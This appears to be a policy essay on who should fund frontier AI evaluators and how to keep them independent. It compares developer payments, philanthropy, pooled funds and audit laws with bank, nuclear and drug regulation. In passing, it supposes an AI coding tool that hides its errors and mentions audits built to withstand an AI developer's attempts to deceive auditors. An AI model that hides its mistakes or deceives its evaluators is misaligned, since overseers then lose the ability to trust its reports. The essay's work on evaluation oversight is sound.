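The main danger is that the core team stays too small. Founders Pledge writes that CAISI, AISI and the EU AI Office all have to subcontract or rely on outside expertise "simply to fulfil their basic mandates". The claim seems exaggerated for AISI but is easier to believe of CAISI, which had about 30 people. When budgets are tight, buying another study looks cheaper than hiring another employee, but an institute that does this every year will end up with reports it can't check. It should build the core team first,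 because new employees may need most of a year to become fully useful, while a government with a list of approved suppliers can hire a specialist firm in a month.

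## Who should pay, and what keeps the evaluators independent?

A core team needs money every year, and anyone who can stop the payments has some influence over what the team reports. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money" (reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). The money can come from five main sources.

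| Source of money | Who can cut it off | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | legislature or ministers | evaluators owe the developer nothing | political pressure |
| Compulsory fee on developers | legislature | can grow with the industry | a few large payers may gain influence |
| Direct payment by the developer | the developer under test | can start within days | evaluators who want the next contract may soften their reports |
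| Philanthropy | donors | neither developers nor ministers control it | donors may lose interest, or own shares in a developer |
| Pooled fund | the contributors | no developer pays its own evaluator | contributors may leave if the fund is voluntary |

Some tests probably need public money, whoever pays for the rest. One evaluator told Axios that his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws to test responsibly whether a model can exploit them. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. An intelligence agency may already know of suitable flaws, and it is a more natural buyer than a charity.

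### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic's payments to Accenture show both the appeal of direct payment and the problem with it. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, about 14 times the $14.2 million estimated earlier for a mixed programme covering six developers. The figure is an expectation rather than a budget, and it is unclear how much will pay for evaluators inside Anthropic, but no government has offered close to that amount.

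Accenture is also one of Anthropic's most valuable partners. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

On the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, they wrote that an evaluator should not:

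- belong to a frontier developer or have one in charge of it;
- have other significant commercial business with a frontier developer;
- accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture has other significant business with Anthropic. If its evaluators discovered that Claude Code often hid errors, publishing this would embarrass a partner and worry the clients to whom Accenture recommends Claude. Accenture would therefore have a reason to soften the report even if nobody at Anthropic asked it to. Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, for much the same reason.

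Anthropic argues that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice, which is a relevant qualification. Accenture is also large enough to hire evaluators faster than a non-profit with 35 employees. But even if a government paid for the evaluations, Accenture would still have its other business with Anthropic, so it would be a more credible evaluator of a developer whose products it doesn't sell.

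Apollo Research thinks developers should pay, but under strict rules. In its published norms, it generally asks for a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and any grant or investment from a developer it tests or expects to test. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluations. These rules prevent crude forms of bribery, but they can't remove the hope of another contract next year, which is more likely to compromise a small company with few possible customers.

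### METR's refusal of payment

METR accepts no payment for risk assessments and relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists based at TED. In October 2024, RAND (2024) announced that the project had committed about $38 million to joint work by RAND and METR. More recent commitments to METR, about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, would cover its 35 employees for five years at the annual $400,000 per person assumed earlier, which is longer than most public institutes can plan ahead.

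METR has tightened its rules on donations as it has grown. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in a post under the username elizabethbarnes that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, it was open to donations from developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier developer. This is stricter than the rule at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that it had taken money from developers' current and former employees below executive level.

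METR still gets free use of models from the developers it assesses. A developer could withdraw this after an unwelcome report, and METR would then have to pay to use the models or run fewer tests. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. He is right that a donor can have an interest in a company without working for it. But METR's published disagreements with two Anthropic risk reports are some evidence against favouritism.

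The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues more broadly that outside evaluation has ended up helping AI companies. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still make that developer look more trustworthy, particularly if customers hear that METR tested a model but never read what METR found. This is a good reason to publish the limits of each test prominently, but not to stop testing. The attack on Hugging Face would be much harder to understand without outside investigators.

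METR already gets some government money. It lists the UK's AISI among its donors and has a small contract to advise the EU AI Office on loss-of-control risks. British taxpayers may therefore be helping to fund the METR team inside Anthropic, though the donor list doesn't show what each gift pays for. A government that wanted to fund an embedded team openly could start by giving a larger gift and stating its purpose.

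### A fund or a clearinghouse

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes how the pooled funding that Anthropic favours could work. Developers would pay into a fund, and an independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors. The fund would set minimum standards for assessors, such as experience of red-teaming and good internal security. Having an independent manager would also make rivals less likely to break competition law by pooling their money.

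In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to those developers.

Who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays. Experts told Reuters that they were concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own, as CNA reported. An evaluator that the developer can't hire or fire can report a problem without risking its job.

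Pollution auditing provides unusually good evidence on how hiring and pay affect auditors' independence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about a model's motives. But the result suggests that letting companies hire their own auditors is a major cause of dishonest audits.

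Voluntary membership is the weak part of the Federation's proposal. A developer that expected a bad report could decline to join, or leave if it were already a member. Congress could discourage leaving, for example by letting federal agencies buy AI systems only from members. A compulsory fee would be simpler, but it would require a new law.

Assigning evaluators would also be harder than it was in Gujarat. Only a few groups can examine a frontier developer, and several already have agreements with the companies they would have to judge. If the clearinghouse excluded every group with a recent tie, it might have none left to assign.

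### Laws that require audits

Laws that require audits, such as Illinois SB 315, oblige developers to buy evaluations. The Great American AI Act would go further by making frontier developers use federally licensed auditors, although Transformer notes that developers wouldn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations. An article in Fortune (2026) welcomed a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, because it would create a market for independent verification and draw engineers and insurers into it. Brundage has suggested that companies that buy AI models, and the insurers that cover them, may demand audits even if no law requires them.

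A law requiring audits can create demand for evaluators much faster than they can be trained. If ten developers each needed an annual audit of 100 evaluator-weeks, roughly the size of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, the audits would take 1,000 evaluator-weeks a year. If each person supplied 33 of those weeks, the work would require about 30 people, which is about as many as CAISI employed in the summer of 2026 and almost as many as METR did. Most of them would have to come from existing evaluation bodies, and private auditors could easily outbid a government that can't pay salaries above $250,000.

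Audit laws could weaken public evaluation for a few years by raising evaluators' pay. Developers can afford the higher prices, but CAISSI would lose the people it needs to judge the quality of the audits. In the longer run, higher pay should attract more engineers to the field, which is the best argument for such laws. A government that passes one should fund training at its own institute at the same time.

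The shortage also makes shallow audits tempting. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* proposes four "assurance levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that could withstand an attempt to deceive the auditor. It finds that even the best current assessments lack features normal in established industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information. Unless the law specifies a level, developers will probably choose the cheapest audit that complies.

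The auditors also need oversight. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October that auditors could report to a company's board while officials kept the power to verify compliance. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said, as MeriTalk reported. Officials will be able to do little with that power if they have no technical staff.

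### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who for decades have worked inside the companies they supervise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, charges them a fee twice a year, based mainly on their assets. It doesn't depend on Congress for an appropriation, so its examiners can keep working when Congress fails to pass a budget. The OCC also replaces the lead examiner at each large bank every five years, so that no lead examiner spends a career with the same managers.

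The danger of relying on fees became clear at a sister agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a Senate report published in 2011, found that one bank, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. Examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008, but the agency did little to make the bank correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress voted to abolish the agency two years later. Lenders could also change regulators, as Countrywide did when it left the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, so a strict regulator risked losing income.

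Dependence on fees is a bigger problem in frontier AI than in banking because there are far fewer companies to pay them. If six developers shared a fee equally, each would supply 17% of the evaluators' income, a larger share than Washington Mutual ever supplied to its regulator. If the fee rose with revenue, the largest one or two developers might supply most of the income. With so few companies paying, a fee protects the evaluators' independence only if a developer can't reduce it by complaining, leaving or choosing a friendlier evaluator.

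Deference has causes other than fees. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest banks, is funded mainly by income from its own assets. After the financial crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate what had gone wrong. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred to the banks and feared to speak up. One person he interviewed had seen this "capture" begin within three weeks of starting the job. The New York Fed was never wholly separate from the industry, since local banks elect six of its nine directors, but the people Beim interviewed described a more ordinary reason for deference. Examiners needed information from bankers and found it easier to get by staying friendly.

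The question returned in 2014, when ProPublica and *This American Life* published recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner, had secretly made while assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed said it had fired her for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right. The recordings led to a Senate hearing that November, where senators asked whether junior examiners could get an unwelcome finding past their own managers.

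Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI will face the same pressures, because they share offices and technical interests with the staff they observe and may have friends among them. But bank examiners have more authority, because they work for agencies that can fine a bank, restrict its business or remove its managers. They can also check a bank against set requirements, such as the capital it must hold. An AI evaluator can find that a company's monitoring is poor, but no law defines how good it has to be.

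### Resident nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They live nearby, walk around the plant and read its records, while specialists visit from the NRC's regional offices. A resident can normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years.

A 2019 law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover roughly its whole budget from the companies it regulates, apart from certain activities that Congress excludes. The money goes to the Treasury, and Congress decides how much the NRC may spend, so a power company that dislikes an inspector's report can't punish the NRC by withholding its fee. But the NRC is still exposed to pressure from Congress because it needs an appropriation, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) does not.

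Resident inspectors can miss serious problems even under good rules. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for years while NRC inspectors were on site. A few months before the discovery, the NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection. The agency's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the NRC had done this largely to limit the cost to the plant's owner. Sending the fee to the Treasury had not stopped the regulator from considering the company's finances.

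The mixed programme proposed earlier for AI developers also has two residents per site, but two people can cover much more of a power plant than of an AI developer. A reactor stays in one place and changes little from year to year, and its licence describes how it should operate, so an inspector can learn what normal operation looks like. An AI developer trains new models every few months in data centres that may be hundreds of miles from its offices, and nobody yet knows what normal operation looks like for a company that uses thousands of AI agents. Seven years is also too long a posting for AI, because almost everything a resident had learned about GPT-4 in 2023 would be out of date by now.

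### Drug reviews paid for by user fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had too few reviewers in the 1980s, so companies waited years for decisions on new drugs. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. The fees sped up reviews. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

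The deadlines may have harmed drug safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that manufacturers or the FDA later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The odds of a later "black box" warning, the most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

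Those estimates are very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn, and the plausible range for the withdrawal figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied that the study contained data errors and that the differences were no longer statistically significant once they corrected these. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the drugs in the bunch had more safety problems. The later study makes it harder to blame the pattern on a few wrong dates, but neither study was an experiment, and drugs approved near a deadline may simply be the difficult cases.

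If the effect is real, the deadline is a more likely cause than the fee. A company pays the FDA whether or not the agency approves its drug, so the payment doesn't reward approval. But the industry negotiates the review targets with the FDA every five years, when the fees come up for renewal, and an agency that relies on the money has a strong reason to meet them. AI developers would probably offer to fund evaluators in a similar way if the evaluators promised to finish before launch, and governments should accept the money without agreeing to that condition.

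The FDA is a poor guide to AI in other ways. It can keep a drug off the market, while American and British AI evaluators can't stop a launch, so they may face greater time pressure than FDA reviewers. Drug companies also run trials for years and submit the results, which means FDA reviewers mostly check existing evidence. AI evaluators have to produce much of their own evidence, sometimes in a few days.

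### Political pressure on the American centre

Public funding protects evaluators from pressure by developers but exposes them to political pressure. In 2026, the administration put pressure on CAISI by changing its leadership and stopping its publications, while its appropriation stayed at $10 million.

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. He was a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reported that some people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. Hiring a developer's former employee raises a fair question about independence, but disclosure and recusal can usually resolve it, and the administration could have considered it before hiring him. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google,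 Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. The halt to published reports followed in June. After Burns's replacement resigned, the head of NIST became acting director while keeping his existing job.

By autumn the centre was moving closer to the White House. CNA relayed a report by The Information that about six months earlier the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three senior officials the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The informal reporting line that ABC News described in November also suggested closer ties to the White House.

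Critics of the arrangement told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Siegel Singh, who also helped write the clearinghouse proposal, said she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" could make policy. The fear is reasonable because the president has called for industry to police itself and regards AI as a race that America must win. A report that a leading American model was dangerous would make both positions harder to defend. An informal reporting line makes the risk harder to judge, since it may leave no record of who asked for a change.

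The opposing argument is that the centre needs allies in the White House. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Others told the Associated Press that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because independence had not given CAISI much influence over the decision to block Mythos and Fable.

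Britain's AISI suggests that evaluators can be close to power without losing their voice. It advises the Prime Minister and still publishes detailed results.

The June ban on publication is a greater threat than the reporting line, because outsiders can't detect a softened finding if they never see any findings. No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a result. The optimists will have been right about the move if the centre starts publishing again and gets a larger budget, but neither had happened by early November.

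### Safeguards that the evidence supports

A compulsory fee, fixed by law for about five years, would avoid most of the problems above. For the $14.2 million mixed programme, six developers would pay about $2.4 million each. The law should set the formula so that no developer can bargain over its share, and the evaluation body should be able to draw the money without an annual vote, as the OCC can. The body should receive the same amount whether it finishes an evaluation before or after a launch. If the launch comes first, the evaluators can publish a list of the tests they haven't finished. Until such a law passes, taxes are the best source of funding, preferably through a multi-year settlement like AISI's.

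The public body should decide who examines each developer. A developer could object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as recent work for a rival, but it shouldn't be able to pick the replacement.

Three years is a sensible length for a resident's posting. That is shorter than in banking or nuclear power because AI changes faster, but long enough to justify the time a newcomer spends learning a company's systems. The two residents at a developer should leave at different times, so that the one who stays can teach the newcomer. Departing residents should return to the core team, because moving straight to a rival developer would alarm both companies.

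Rotation can't help much if deference begins within weeks, as it did in Beim's account. Residents therefore need a supervisor who works elsewhere and doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. They also need a way to record disagreements in a form their own managers can't delete. Tech Policy Press recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which two people must approve an important decision. For a serious finding, one of the two should come from outside the resident team.

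American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank for one year after they stop supervising it. Residents at AI developers need a similar rule, since the company they examine may be able to offer them several times their salary. The ban should cover only that company. There are so few frontier developers that a ban on all of them would shut residents out of their profession and make hiring even harder. Residents could spend the year on the core team at full pay. If four of the 12 residents finished their postings each year, this would cost $1.6 million annually, but the institute would get a year of experienced work from each.

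A statute should require the evaluation body to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, since METR needed nine weeks to review four companies. CAISI had no such duty, so the administration could stop its reports without changing any law. Secret details could go to a legislative committee instead of being published. Evaluators should also be able to say when they disagree with a redaction, as METR can at Anthropic.

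Protecting the director is harder in the United States than in Britain. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. One of those decisions, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. A fixed term for the head of CAISSI might therefore offer little protection.

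Congress could instead put some of the evaluation work outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre, which a private organisation would run under a long-term government contract. The centre could compete with industry for staff, which CAISI can't, and the president couldn't dismiss its director directly. But the Commerce Department would still control the contract, so the contract would have to include the centre's right to publish.
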